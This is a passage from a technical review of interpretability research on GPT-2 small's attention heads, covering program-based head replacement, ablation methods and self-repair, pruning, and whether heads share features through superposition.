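Hayes and colleagues also tested the programs by substituting their outputs for heads' attention patterns while the model ran, leaving the rest of each head unchanged. They started with the best-matched heads and worked down the list, keeping earlier replacements in place. This is stricter than replacing heads one at a time, because fewer intact heads remain to compensate.

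The first measure was perplexity, the exponential of the model's average loss, on the kind of stories used to make the programs. Replacing 25% of the heads with programs raised perplexity by 16%, which is a rise of about 0.15 in the loss. In GPT-2 small, 25% is 36 heads. The arrangement of the attention clearly matters, since replacing heads with a simple positional pattern did much more damage. In TinyLlama, which has 704 heads, replacing only 5% of them this way raised perplexity by more than 1,000%.

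Programs that matched a head better also tended to raise perplexity less when they replaced it. The rank correlation between the match and the rise in perplexity was below −0.9 for every model. Hayes and colleagues take this as evidence that the match measures functional similarity. But first-token attention could produce the same correlation, because a head that nearly always attends to the first token is easy to match, and replacing it is also likely to do little harm.

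The second measure was accuracy on six sets of multiple-choice questions about science, everyday situations, and cause and effect. Replacing up to 30–40% of the heads did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the four models. Replacing a few heads improved accuracy in some models. A perfect imitation would leave accuracy unchanged, so the improvement must come from something the programs changed or left out. Hayes and colleagues suggest that it may resemble the effect of pruning, which removes heads altogether.

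For first-token heads, comparing a program with setting the head's output to zero is less informative than it seems. A program that makes a head attend only to the first token removes all the information the head carried from later tokens, much as zeroing does. It could still do better than zeroing because the head keeps writing a constant vector, which later layers may rely on. Replacing the head's output with its average would be a fairer comparison because it would keep a similar constant.

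A program of the wrong type is also an easy baseline to beat, because it makes the head read real information from the wrong places and add it to the residual stream, which can do more harm than adding nothing. A program that beats both zeroing and a wrong-type program might therefore only be avoiding damage. To show that it captures the head's role, one would need to check that it departs from the usual pattern on the same texts and in the same way as the head.

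### The claim about 30 to 40% of heads

Hayes and colleagues conclude that their method almost completely captures the functional role of up to 30–40% of all heads. In GPT-2 small that would be 43 to 58 heads, far more than studies of single heads have covered. The evidence supports the weaker claim that the model can answer the test questions about as well when simple rules determine where those heads attend.

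A program replaces only a head's attention pattern. The head keeps its trained value and output matrices, so the program doesn't describe what the head writes. On the sentences about Mary and John, a program that attends to the right name could match the attention patterns of both L9H9 and L10H7, although L9H9 raises the score of that name and L10H7 lowers it.

The best-matched heads are replaced first, which also favours the result. They probably include many that attend mainly to the first token and matter little on these tests, so the 30–40% figure counts the easiest heads to replace. Hayes and colleagues acknowledge that many high-scoring programs are not particularly complex, that a substantial fraction of heads still match poorly, and that they have not fully characterised the heads of any model. They attribute most of the later drop in question answering to the poorly matched heads.

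The questions are also an insensitive test. Perplexity rises steadily as programs replace heads, so the model's predictions are changing even while its accuracy on the questions stays about the same. A small model that scores only slightly above chance on a set of questions also has little accuracy to lose.

These programs are also limited because they take the text as input, while a head reads the residual stream, which contains the results of all the earlier layers. For example, L10H7 attends to earlier tokens that the model is about to predict, so an accurate program for it would need its own way to predict the next token, which is the task the whole model is trained to do.

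Luger and colleagues give an example from Claude Haiku 3.5 in which the words alone don't explain a head's attention. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attends from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had read the name of a Zambian charity and written features for Zambia at the "a". When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. The later head seems to respond to a mismatch between countries. A program that treats "a" only as a word could not reproduce this.

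### Rules for what activates a head's features

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, also looked for descriptions that a computer can check, but they included part of each head's output. They trained a separate sparse autoencoder on the output of each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and searched for rules that predict when each output feature is active.

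Most of the rules pair a feature earlier in the text with a feature at the current position. For one feature of L0H0, the best rule is "If" earlier and "then" at the current position. To find such rules, Friedman and colleagues split the residual stream entering a head into features and used the head's weights to compute two scores. The first measures how strongly a feature at the current position draws attention to an earlier feature, and the second measures how much the earlier feature then adds to the output feature. Hayes and colleagues' programs have no counterpart to the second score.

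The tests covered 100 features for each head, and about 100 rules were enough to describe most features well. The rules generally fit worse in later layers, whereas Hayes and colleagues found the reverse. The two results are compatible because the rules are scored on how well they predict when a head writes something, and a head's attention to the first token does not improve that score.

The test is fairly easy, though. It covers only whether a feature is active, and it compares the 100 texts that activate the feature most with 100 that do not activate it at all. This leaves out weak and ambiguous cases. The rules can also be read directly only in layer 0, where each input feature corresponds to particular tokens. In later layers, the rules refer to features that themselves need an explanation.

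Friedman and colleagues also found rules that someone reading only the texts that activate a feature would probably miss. One feature is active at the end of web addresses, when "com" follows "://". If "twitter" occurs in the text, it draws the attention away and suppresses the feature. Such distractors are common, but different passages of the paper put the share of features that have one at over a fourth, over a third, or a majority, perhaps because they count different sets. In layer 0, each copy of a distracting word added to the start of a text, up to four, lowered the feature's activation further.

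A few features depend on how often a word occurs. One of them, in L0H10, tends to be more active when "games" has occurred several times. This feature alone cannot resolve the doubt about whether L0H10 is a duplicate-token head, but neither the duplicate-token score nor a program matched on simple stories was likely to reveal a dependence on the number of earlier copies.

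## Ablation and pruning: which heads the model can do without

A program can match a head's attention pattern without showing whether the model needs the head. Ablation tests this by replacing the head's output. If $L(x)$ is the model's loss on a text $x$, and $L_{-h}(x)$ is its loss without the output of head $h$, the head's importance is the average rise:

$$I(h) = \mathbb{E}_x\bigl[\,L_{-h}(x) - L(x)\,\bigr]$$

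A rise of 0.03 in the loss means the model gives the right next token about 3% less probability on average. The size of the rise depends on the texts, what replaces the head's output, and how later layers respond to the replacement.

Some studies compare the ablated model's predictions with the full model's instead of with the actual next token. This measures how much removing the head changes the predictions, whether or not the change improves them. The result can't be negative, so it can't show that removing a head would help.

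### What to write in the head's place

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage from replacing a head's output. The replacement deletes the head's information about the current text, and it can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. Suppose L9H9's output on the sentence about Mary and John is replaced with its output on a text about Alice. The model loses the head's support for "Mary" and gains support for "Alice". Only the lost support measures how much the model relied on the head.

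Four replacements are in common use or have a good argument behind them:

- Zero: the head writes nothing. This also removes the part of its output that is the same on every text. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, argues that later layers are calibrated to this constant part, so zeroing makes heads look more important than they are. (This is a different Wang from the one who led the Mary and John study.)
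- Mean: the head writes its average output over many texts. The constant part survives, but the average may be a vector that the head never writes on any real text.
- Resample: the head writes its output on another text, chosen at random. The vector is realistic, but it carries information about the wrong text.
- Optimal constant: the head always writes the one vector that does the least damage on average.

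The optimal constant can't give a larger rise than the other three. Let $g(a)$ be the average damage when the head writes the same vector $a$ on every text. Zero ablation gives $g(0)$ and mean ablation gives $g(\bar a)$, where $\bar a$ is the average output. Both are values of $g$, so neither can be below its minimum. Resampling writes a different vector $A$ each time, independently of the text, so its damage is an average of values of $g$, and an average can't be below the minimum either:

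$$\min_a g(a) \;\le\; g(0), \qquad \min_a g(a) \;\le\; g(\bar a), \qquad \min_a g(a) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_A[\,g(A)\,]$$

For example, if resampling draws three outputs equally often and they do damage of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.08, it scores the average, 0.05. Using the first output every time would score 0.02, and some other vector may score even lower.

The guarantee holds only if all the replacements are constants of the same kind, tested on the same texts with the same measure of damage. An average computed separately for each token position, for example, could do less damage than a single vector used at every position. There is no formula for the best constant. Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent, so they may not reach the true minimum.

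They compared the methods on the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small by ablating each attention head and each MLP and measuring the damage against the full model's predictions. Two of the methods replace a component's output using sentences with the names changed. The last column shows how well each method's ranking of the components agrees with the ranking obtained by substituting the component's output on such a sentence, which they regard as the best of the earlier methods where a suitable altered sentence exists.

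| Replacement | Optimal constant's damage as a share of this method's (median component) | Rank correlation with the altered-sentence method |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over altered sentences | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |
| Output on an altered sentence | 88.9% | 1 |

Replacing a component's output with zero typically does about nine times as much damage as replacing it with the optimal constant, and replacing it with the mean does about three times as much. Li and Janson attribute all of the excess to spoofing, because the optimal constant contains no more information about the text than the other replacements do. By that reasoning, two thirds of a typical effect under mean ablation comes from the replacement rather than the loss of the head.

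The ablation method also changes which components look important. Zeroing gives the ranking that deviates most, with a correlation of 0.590. This affects how to read the test of L10H2 described earlier, which zeroed the heads of layer 10.

A constant fitted to a narrow task can hide a head's contribution. Every sentence in the Mary and John set should be completed with a name, so a constant can supply whatever helps the model predict a name. A head that contributed only this would score near zero, although the model uses it. On varied text, a single constant can't supply what helps in every context, and the optimal constant might lie closer to the mean. Li and Janson's comparison doesn't cover varied text.

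Ablations also differ in which later computations they allow to change. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* distinguishes a full ablation from a "pattern-preserving" one, which removes the head's output but keeps the original attention patterns of all later heads. The paper's main results use the pattern-preserving version, which would make L4H11 look nearly useless because its best-known effect is on where the induction heads attend.

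### Single heads on ordinary text

Nobody seems to have published a table of how much the loss on ordinary text rises when each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads is ablated. The closest work is Rushing and Nanda's *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024). They resample-ablated individual heads in several families of models, using a million tokens for GPT-2 small, and measured the change in the logit of the correct next token rather than the change in loss. They plot one point per head but don't list values by name.

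They call the importance of components extremely heavy-tailed, meaning that a few matter far more than the rest. A single head also adds much to the correct token's logit at only a few positions, so they mostly study the 2% of tokens where a head's direct contribution is largest.

Two heads have ablation figures for the loss itself. Wang mean-ablated L4H11 on 32 passages of 256 tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text, and the loss rose by 0.03. McDougall and colleagues mean-ablated L10H7 on OpenWebText, where the average loss is about 3.03. They cut its various paths to the output, and the losses in their chart stay below about 3.045, which suggests that ablating the head raises the loss by about 0.01. The texts differ, so the two figures are only roughly comparable, and they don't show which of the other 142 heads would raise the loss most if ablated.

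Removing a head can improve some predictions. Rushing and Nanda found tokens on which the right answer's logit rose after an ablation. No published result shows that removing a particular head from GPT-2 small lowers the average loss on ordinary text. Such heads are probably rare, because training should have scaled down a head's output if that improved predictions on the training text. This argument is weaker for text unlike the training data, and weaker still for a single task. For example, the model did better without L10H7 on the prompts about days of the week.

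### Self-repair

Spoofing makes a head look more important than it is, and self-repair makes it look less important.

Rushing and Nanda measure it with two numbers. The head's direct effect is what its output adds to the logit of the right token, as in direct logit attribution. If nothing after the head reacted, ablating it would lower the logit by that amount. Any difference is self-repair:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

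If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" found self-repair on ordinary text in the later layers of many models. It was almost never complete, and it varied too much for simple rules such as "later layers restore 70%". For one head, the compensation might be zero on one token and exceed the head's whole direct effect on the next. For some heads with a large direct effect, the drop in the logit had no clear relation to the size of that effect.

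Part of the repair needs no other head at all. Before computing the logits, the model divides the final residual stream by a scale $S$, which is proportional to the stream's length. Heads often write in a direction that the stream already points in, so removing one shortens the stream. Dividing by the smaller scale $S'$ then enlarges everything that remains. If the ablated head's output feeds only the final stream, the logit changes by

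$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Bigl(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Bigr)\,\text{logit} \;+\; \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

Suppose the right token's logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and the scale shrinks by 2%, so that $S/S' = 1.02$. The first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21, less than half of the 0.5 it would fall if the scale stayed the same.

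Rushing and Nanda checked the scale for one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, on the tokens where its direct effect was largest. The scale shrank on 91% of those tokens under resampling, on 99% under mean ablation, and on all of them under zero ablation. They estimate that this mechanism makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. Elsewhere they give 30% as its share of all self-repair, which is a different quantity, and they advise treating the figure as a rough guide. They suggest either freezing the scale during an ablation or avoiding zero ablation.

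Another part of the repair comes from MLP neurons that partly cancel what a head wrote. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In four models, including GPT-2 small, a few neurons in the last MLP often accounted for much of the repair. These neurons differ from one text to the next. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

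An earlier paper, *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), reported a larger effect in a language model with 7 billion parameters. It used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of a whole attention layer with that layer's output on other prompts. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the model, later attention layers and MLPs together restored about 70% of the lost logit. This figure is for whole layers on factual prompts, so it doesn't transfer to a single head in GPT-2 small.

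The model in the Hydra study showed self-repair even though it was trained without dropout. This counts against the suggestion by Wang and colleagues that dropout produced the backup name movers, though dropout may still have strengthened self-repair in GPT-2 small.

### The share due to copy suppression

McDougall and colleagues measured how much of the self-repair on the Mary and John sentences comes from the two negative name movers, L10H7 and L11H10. They ablated the name movers and recorded how much each later head's direct contribution to the gap between "Mary" and "John" changed. The negative name movers supplied 39% of the total change, because they have less to suppress without the name movers.

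The backup name movers work the other way round. They attend less to "Mary" when the name movers are copying it, but attend more to it and copy it when the name movers are missing. It is still unclear what signal distinguishes them from the negative heads. McDougall and colleagues removed the direction for "Mary" from what the earlier heads pass on, and this hardly changed most backup heads' contributions to the gap, so the signal that controls them must lie mainly in other directions.

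McDougall and colleagues also measured how L11H10 responds to L10H7. They cut the paths by which L10H7 influences later layers but left its direct effect in place, and the loss rose because L11H10 now suppressed tokens that L10H7 had already suppressed. When they left the connection to L11H10 intact, the loss rose only about half as much. In an ordinary ablation of L10H7, L11H10 makes up for part of the missing suppression, so the estimate of 0.01 probably understates L10H7's contribution.

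Copy suppression explains 39% of self-repair on one task, and nobody has published the share it explains on ordinary text. Replacing a head's output with the optimal constant reduces spoofing, but later layers can still compensate for the ablated head.

### Removing several heads together

Removing a head along with the heads that might replace it reveals some of this redundancy. Wang tested copying in GPT-2 small this way. He computed the composition scores between all pairs of heads from the weights, linked the pairs with exceptional scores, and grouped the linked heads with a clustering algorithm. One group of 30 heads includes L4H11, the five strongest induction heads (L5H1, L5H5, L6H9, L7H2 and L7H10), and the name movers L9H6 and L9H9.

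Wang then gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. Without ablation, the loss is 12.61 on the first half, where nothing is predictable, and 0.21 on the second. The difference, 12.40, measures how well the model copies. He mean-ablated parts of the group and recorded how much of that difference disappeared and how much the loss rose on the Pile passages. For comparison, he measured how much copying declined when he removed random heads from the same layers.

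| Heads removed | Number | Copying lost | Copying lost with random heads (median) | Rise in loss on the Pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L4H11 | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% | 0.03 |
| The five induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% | 0.09 |
| The other 24 heads | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% | 0.21 |
| L4H11 and the other 24 | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% | 0.31 |
| The whole group | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% | 0.51 |

Zeroing the top induction head has little effect in the GPT-2 family, but removing all five heads raises the loss on the repeated half from 0.21 to 7.65 (second row). The five heads do much of the copying, and the weak effect of removing one is best explained by the presence of the other four. The model still copies better than chance without any of them.

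Removing the heads separately also does less total damage than removing them together. Removing L4H11 destroys 1.9% of copying and removing the 24 destroys 13.5%, but removing all 25 destroys 72.9%. The 24 must be able to replace L4H11 to a large extent. Perhaps they include weaker previous-token heads, which would also supply the keys that induction needs, but Wang doesn't test this. The same thing happens on ordinary text, where the rises for the three separate parts add up to 0.33, about a third less than the rise of 0.51 for the whole group.

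Rushing and Nanda observed informally that induction and previous-token heads don't seem to be self-repaired. Wang's results don't fit this observation well, at least for L4H11. The two claims may be about different things. Rushing and Nanda study changes in later components' direct effect on the logits, whereas another previous-token head could already be sending the same information as L4H11 without changing its behaviour.

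The results for the group of 24 call for some caution because one of the five random sets of the same size destroyed 36.1% of copying, far more than the group did. Wang also doesn't report the loss on the Pile for random sets, so we can't tell from the table whether a rise of 0.21 is high for 24 heads.

Redundancy is greater in larger models. Removing the five top induction heads destroyed only 4.7% of copying in GPT-2 medium and 3.6% in GPT-2 large, although removing the corresponding groups of 47 and 184 heads abolished nearly all of it. (In GPT-2 large the larger removal also did heavy damage on ordinary text.)

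### Pruning

Pruning means removing heads permanently, usually to make a model smaller or faster. Later work followed two studies from 2019. Michel and colleagues showed that ablating individual heads often doesn't significantly reduce performance. Voita and colleagues concluded that specialised heads matter most and the rest can be pruned. Both studies used other models, so their results don't show which heads GPT-2 small could lose.

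Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, pruned GPT-2 small itself. He gave the model 500 examples from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems in words, and recorded which position each head attended to most. From these records he computed an importance score for each head $i$:

$$\phi_i = H_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j \ne i} I(i;j)$$

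$H_i$ is the entropy of head $i$'s record, which is high when the record varies across examples. $I(i;j)$ is the mutual information between the records of two heads in the same layer, which is high when one record predicts the other. Bouchaffra removed the lowest-scoring heads in each layer and reports no retraining afterwards.

| Share of heads removed | Perplexity on GSM8K | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
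| None | 28.4 | – |
| 5% (one head in each layer) | 30.1 | 0.06 |
| 10% | 31.6 | 0.11 |
| 20% (two or three in each layer) | 33.4 | 0.16 |
| 20%, chosen at random | about 38.0 | 0.29 |

The last column shows the rise in log perplexity. At 20%, pruning the chosen heads raised it by little more than half as much as pruning random ones, and the model ran 22% faster. Below about 12%, random choices were sometimes better.

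The score is open to doubt. With 500 examples, the entropy of a record can't exceed the natural logarithm of 500, about 6.21. In the first layer of BERT, another model in the study, nearly all the pairwise values are at that maximum. In GPT-2 small's first layer, they range from about 5.4 to 6.2. Almost every example therefore seems to produce a different record, and the score mainly picks out heads that repeat the same record on different texts.

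L0H1 scored low and was pruned at every level. It attends mostly from each token to itself, and the score penalises such regular attention. But a head that always reads the current token can still pass on a great deal of information about it, so a low score doesn't mean the head contributes little. The score might also mark L4H11 as expendable, since that head nearly always attends one position back.

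Bouchaffra also chose the heads and measured the damage on the same kind of text, so the damage could be greater on web pages or code.

Whether GPT-2 small can do without 40% of its heads depends on the task. Hayes and colleagues zeroed heads in order of how well programs matched them, and compared the results with those from replacing the heads with the programs. The model with zeroed heads did about as well on multiple-choice questions as the model with programs until about half the heads were gone, but it did worse on stories at every level they tested.

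### A cheap head can have a known role

L4H11's role as a previous-token head is one of the best supported in the model, yet removing the head raises the loss by only 0.03, because other heads can do the same job. Removing L10H7, the most completely described head, probably raises the loss even less.

The opposite case would be a head whose removal does a lot of damage and whose function nobody can explain. No published result identifies one in GPT-2 small. The nearest candidate is Wang's set of 24 heads, whose removal together worsens performance by 0.21, but it is a poor one because at least two of its members, L9H6 and L9H9, have well-tested roles on the Mary and John sentences. The average damage is also under 0.01 per head, about the same as from Bouchaffra's random pruning on mathematics problems. The 24 may be ordinary heads, each with a small effect that nobody has traced.

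A table of how much the loss rises when each head is ablated alone would help identify better candidates for study. With mean ablation, this would take one run over a sample of text to compute the averages and the normal loss, then one run for each of the 144 heads. Self-repair would still hide the importance of some heads, but any undescribed heads whose ablation sharply raised the loss would be the ones to study next.

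## Features shared between heads: whether the head is the right unit

Removing several of GPT-2 small's heads together can do far more damage than removing them one at a time. One explanation is that heads duplicate each other's work. Another is that some functions are spread over several heads, with each head taking part in several functions, which might let a layer hold more functions than it has heads. This is called attention head superposition. If it is common, some of the 144 heads may be hard to describe individually because their functions belong to combinations of heads.

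The idea that heads can share features comes from work on neurons, which showed that a simple network can represent more features than it has neurons if each feature is rarely active. Adam Jermyn, Chris Olah and Tom Henighan extended it to heads in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), a set of research notes that Anthropic asks readers to treat as preliminary.

### Two toy models

Jermyn, Olah and Henighan trained small one-layer transformers on random tokens in which certain patterns occurred more often than chance. In each pattern, an earlier token and the current token together determine the next one. They chose patterns that share the earlier token. For example, if a 0 came earlier, 1 leads to 4 and 2 leads to 5. One head can't make both predictions by attending to the 0, because its OV matrix receives the same input in both cases and so writes the same output.

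When there were more of these patterns than heads, the models spread each pattern over at least two heads. According to the note, studying a head alone can therefore be misleading.

Two months later came a partial retraction. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023), Conerly, Jermyn and Olah reported that two heads are enough to handle a large number of such patterns with zero loss:

- The first head attends from the current token to itself and raises the token that would complete the pattern, such as 4 after 1.
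- The second head attends to the 0 if there is one, and then writes nothing. If there is no 0, it attends to the current token and writes the exact opposite of what the first head wrote.

If the first head writes $u_b$ at the current token $b$, the two outputs sum to $u_b$ when a 0 has occurred and to $u_b - u_b = 0$ when it hasn't. In models trained on the task, the heads did not divide the work this cleanly, and each handled a share of the patterns. Even so, the group was no longer certain that "superposition" was the right word. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* states the objection more bluntly, suggesting that an algorithm that doesn't divide neatly by head may just be one that nobody has understood yet.

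I think the retracted example is still the more useful one for reading heads. Someone who studied only the second head would see it attend to 0 and write nothing, and might dismiss it as inactive. But the fact that it writes nothing here matters, because at other times it cancels the first head's output.

A second toy model, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), gives a clearer case. Its authors generated five random heads with sparse attention patterns and sparse OV matrices, and trained a model to imitate all five with only two. The model learns how much of each original head $f$ to put in each of the two new heads. Call that pair of numbers $m_f$. The same mixture applies to the attention patterns and to the OV matrices, so the output, before a final step that sets negative values to zero, is

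$$\sum_{f,g} (m_f \cdot m_g)\, T_{fg}$$

where $T_{fg}$ is what results from reading with the pattern of head $f$ and writing with the OV matrix of head $g$. Only the terms with $f = g$ belong in the answer. The others vanish if the pairs are at right angles, but at most two directions in a plane can be. If the five were equally spaced around a circle, for instance, neighbours would have a dot product of 0.31 and the rest −0.81, and those unwanted terms would remain as noise.

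The trained model arranged its five heads in a geometry much like the one found in neurons, but only when the OV matrices were sparse, presumably because the unwanted terms then affect few outputs. The toy model can also add and subtract ready-made attention patterns, while a real head has to produce its pattern from a single softmax.

### Evidence from trained models

A head with several roles isn't evidence that any of those roles is shared between heads. Janiak, Mathwin and Heimersheim (2023) described a head with several roles in a four-layer model, and L10H2 seems to be one in GPT-2 small. As Luger and colleagues point out, a head can do unrelated jobs without superposition. A neuron writes in one direction, so later layers need other neurons to tell its meanings apart, whereas a head in GPT-2 small can write in up to 64 independent directions and use a different one for each job.

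He, Wang and colleagues (2025), who are not the He and colleagues who retrained GPT-2 small's architecture, blur this distinction in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*. They list polysemantic heads as evidence of attention superposition and cite the inspection of GPT-2 small as having failed to interpret more than 90% of the heads. The inspection actually reported that about 90% of the heads do at least two things.

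Features that draw on several heads are better evidence that the head is not the right unit. Kissane and colleagues found a "Which" feature in a two-layer model that gets more than 10% of its variance from each of three heads. The layer 2 feature for people's names in GPT-2 small is a similar case. The four letter movers may be another, since their weights show their pattern more clearly together than L8H11's do alone. These are isolated examples, though, and a sparse autoencoder could produce a shared feature by merging two things that the model keeps separate.

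He et al. systematically measured how heads share features in Pythia-160M, which, like GPT-2 small, has 12 layers of 12 heads. They replaced each attention layer with thousands of narrower units, described below, and expressed each unit's output as a combination of the original heads' outputs. For each unit, they then counted the fewest original heads needed to make up 90% of its output.

| Original heads needed | Share of the new units |
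|---|---|
| One | about half |
| Two | about a quarter |
| Three | about an eighth |
| More than three | about an eighth |

The main text of the same paper gives the share of units spread over several heads as about 25%, which fits the table only if "several" means three or more. The 90% cutoff is also strict, since a unit that gets 85% of its output from one head counts as shared. Some of the sharing is between heads that do the same job. For example, one unit that performs induction for the word "you" is split almost equally between L5H0 and L5H7 of Pythia-160M, which are both induction heads. A list by head would describe that case quite well.

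In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues made a more direct comparison in an 18-layer model. They trained a replacement for one attention layer in which each of 100,000 features moves between positions using its own fixed mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. They also trained a version that tied each feature to a single head. At the same error, this second version usually needed two to four times as many active features, and its features more often linked unrelated tokens. Jermyn and colleagues called this a moderate update towards superposition. That caution seems right, because a feature that can mix heads has more freedom to fit the data, whether or not the model itself spreads features across heads.

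They also found signs of sharing across layers. One autoencoder trained on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 together needed roughly half as many active features as two trained separately to reach the same error. If GPT-2 small is similar, even a list organized by layer would split some functions between entries. Its five strongest induction heads are in layers 5, 6 and 7, which is at least compatible with this.

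By the end of that work the group was more confident that superposition exists across both heads and layers. Luger and colleagues, also at Anthropic, wrote in May 2026 that they suspect it but have no confirmed example in a real language model. The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because the group's evidence was that shared features fit the data better, while Luger and colleagues want one worked case of a behaviour that is hard to see in any single head and becomes clear when several are examined together. The heads that track line width in Claude Haiku 3.5 don't qualify, since each makes sense separately.

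### Units proposed in place of heads

Kissane and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 small whose features are an alternative to heads, and the only one discussed here that covers all 12 layers. The features describe what an attention layer writes, but not why it attended to particular positions. Three newer proposals explain more of what happens inside the attention layer.

Jermyn and colleagues tested replacement layers called **multi-token transcoders**. Each feature reads one direction at the earlier position and writes one direction at the current position, using its own fixed mixture of attention patterns to move information between them. Many features have clear patterns. One attends to surprising items, such as the few 2s in a long list of 1s. But the patterns come from the original heads, so this method can't explain them either.

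**Low-rank sparse attention**, or Lorsa, is the method of He and colleagues. It trains a new attention layer to reproduce the old layer's output from the same input. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 units replace 12 heads, and only the 64 most active write at each position. For a unit $u$, the activation at position $i$ is

$$z^u_i = \sum_{j \le i} A^u_{ij}\,\bigl(w^u \cdot x_j\bigr)$$

where $w^u$ is the one direction that it reads. It writes this number along one output direction. The attention weights $A^u_{ij}$ come from new query and key matrices, so here the method does learn its own patterns. Groups of 64 units share each pair of matrices, which leaves 96 separate patterns per layer.

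He and colleagues ran Lorsa on Pythia-160M and Llama-3.1-8B. Many of the units have short descriptions, such as "previous token is 'can' or 'could'", "induction for last names" and "years of birth and death". The researchers had GPT-4o describe each sampled unit and predict its behaviour on new text, then scored the predictions. In 24 comparisons with sparse autoencoder features, Lorsa did better in 6, worse in 3 and about the same in 15.

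The original heads were not scored this way, so the claim that the units are easier to describe than heads rests on the examples. It is probably true, but partly because each unit does so little. The replacement also misses about 11% of the variance in the layer's output in the configurations compared, and most of its units are inactive. Early attempts to find units that feed each other's queries or keys failed. Losing that kind of connection would be a serious drawback for GPT-2 small, where the link from L4H11 to the induction heads is among the best established facts.

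**Parameter decomposition** starts from the weights. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split each weight matrix of a model into a sum of simple pieces, each the product of one input direction and one output direction:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top$$

Training favours pieces of which few are necessary on any given text. It also tests whether the others are unnecessary by switching them off in whatever combination does the most damage. A layer's query matrix covers all its heads, so a single piece can contribute to the queries of several heads, and most of the attention pieces do span several heads. In layer 1, for instance, one key piece and one query piece together detect "it" followed by a verb like "is".

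The model here has four layers, six heads per layer and 67 million parameters. The method found about 10,000 pieces in use, of which 205 were needed at an average position. Using only the pieces judged necessary raised the loss from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, and a long enough search for damaging combinations still broke the model. Bushnaq and colleagues rate the pieces about as interpretable as transcoder features, though in some decompositions they saw signs that one piece was doing two unrelated jobs, as heads are said to do.

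| Unit | Tried on | Applied to GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder feature | several models | all 12 attention layers |
| Multi-token transcoder feature | an 18-layer model | no published result |
| Lorsa unit | Pythia-160M, Llama-3.1-8B | no published result |
| Parameter piece | a four-layer model | one layer, with an earlier method |

According to Bushnaq and colleagues, the single-layer result in the last row did not include the test against deliberately chosen ablations. So nobody has yet replaced GPT-2 small's 144 heads with units that account for both where attention goes and what information it moves.

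### The argument over heads

Heads have strong practical advantages as the unit of analysis. There are exactly 144, they are the same for everyone who downloads the model, and anyone can ablate one without training anything. Learned units depend on the training method, the dictionary size and, as the work on sparse autoencoders showed, partly on the random seed. A head is also a real step in the computation, because the model computes a separate softmax for each head.

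A whole head may sometimes be the right unit. Luger and colleagues examined a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 known from earlier work for picking the answer to multiple-choice questions. On ordinary text, none of its strongest examples were multiple-choice questions. The head seemed to find and copy whatever content the model had marked as relevant, in dialogues and sentiment tasks as well as quizzes. Their best guess is that this is a single role, though they aren't fully convinced. Lorsa, transcoders and sparse autoencoders would all split such a head into many narrow units, because each of their units writes in a single direction. They would also split L5H5's single rule, to copy whatever followed the current token last time, into a separate feature for each token.

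The argument against listing functions by head is that it assumes the head is the right unit. If half of the functions in GPT-2 small are spread over two or more heads, as in the strict count for Pythia-160M, then no single row can fully describe those functions. The rows would describe only parts of them, and studying each head more carefully would only describe the parts better. Luger and colleagues expect heads to be harder to interpret than the units the researchers are looking for, and study heads as a stand-in until someone finds those units.

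### What each view predicts for the unexplained heads

If GPT-2 small's heads each have several roles but rarely share them, then more study should be enough to explain the 130 heads whose top features were not all closely related. Each should split into a handful of describable roles, as L10H2 seems to, and ablating that head alone should impair each of those roles, apart from any self-repair. Tying each feature to a single head should also lose little.

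If heads often share features, many heads that now look miscellaneous should still look that way after people read more of their examples, while features spread evenly across a layer's heads should often have clear meanings. L1H8 would be a good head to test this on, because even its top features come mostly from other heads.

Ablating heads in groups won't by itself show whether they share a function or duplicate it, because both kinds of function survive the loss of one head. Restoring heads one at a time is more informative, because any one head should restore most of the behaviour if the heads are duplicates, but only part of it if they share the function. On acronyms, restoring L8H11 alone recovered much of the third letter's lead, which looks more like duplication. Nobody has run this test on the features that the SAEs spread most evenly across heads.

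Two checks would be easier. SAEs for GPT-2 small already exist, so anyone could count how many heads each feature draws on, as He and colleagues did for Pythia-160M. Comparing free and single-head features, as Jermyn and colleagues did on an 18-layer model, would be a small job on a model of this size.

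## The ledger: how many heads have an established role

Published studies report something specific about 83 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. For 27 of them, an experiment has tested a description of what the head does, and a second kind of evidence supports that description. L10H7 is the only one of the 27 for which researchers have also measured how much of the head's effect on ordinary text the description covers.

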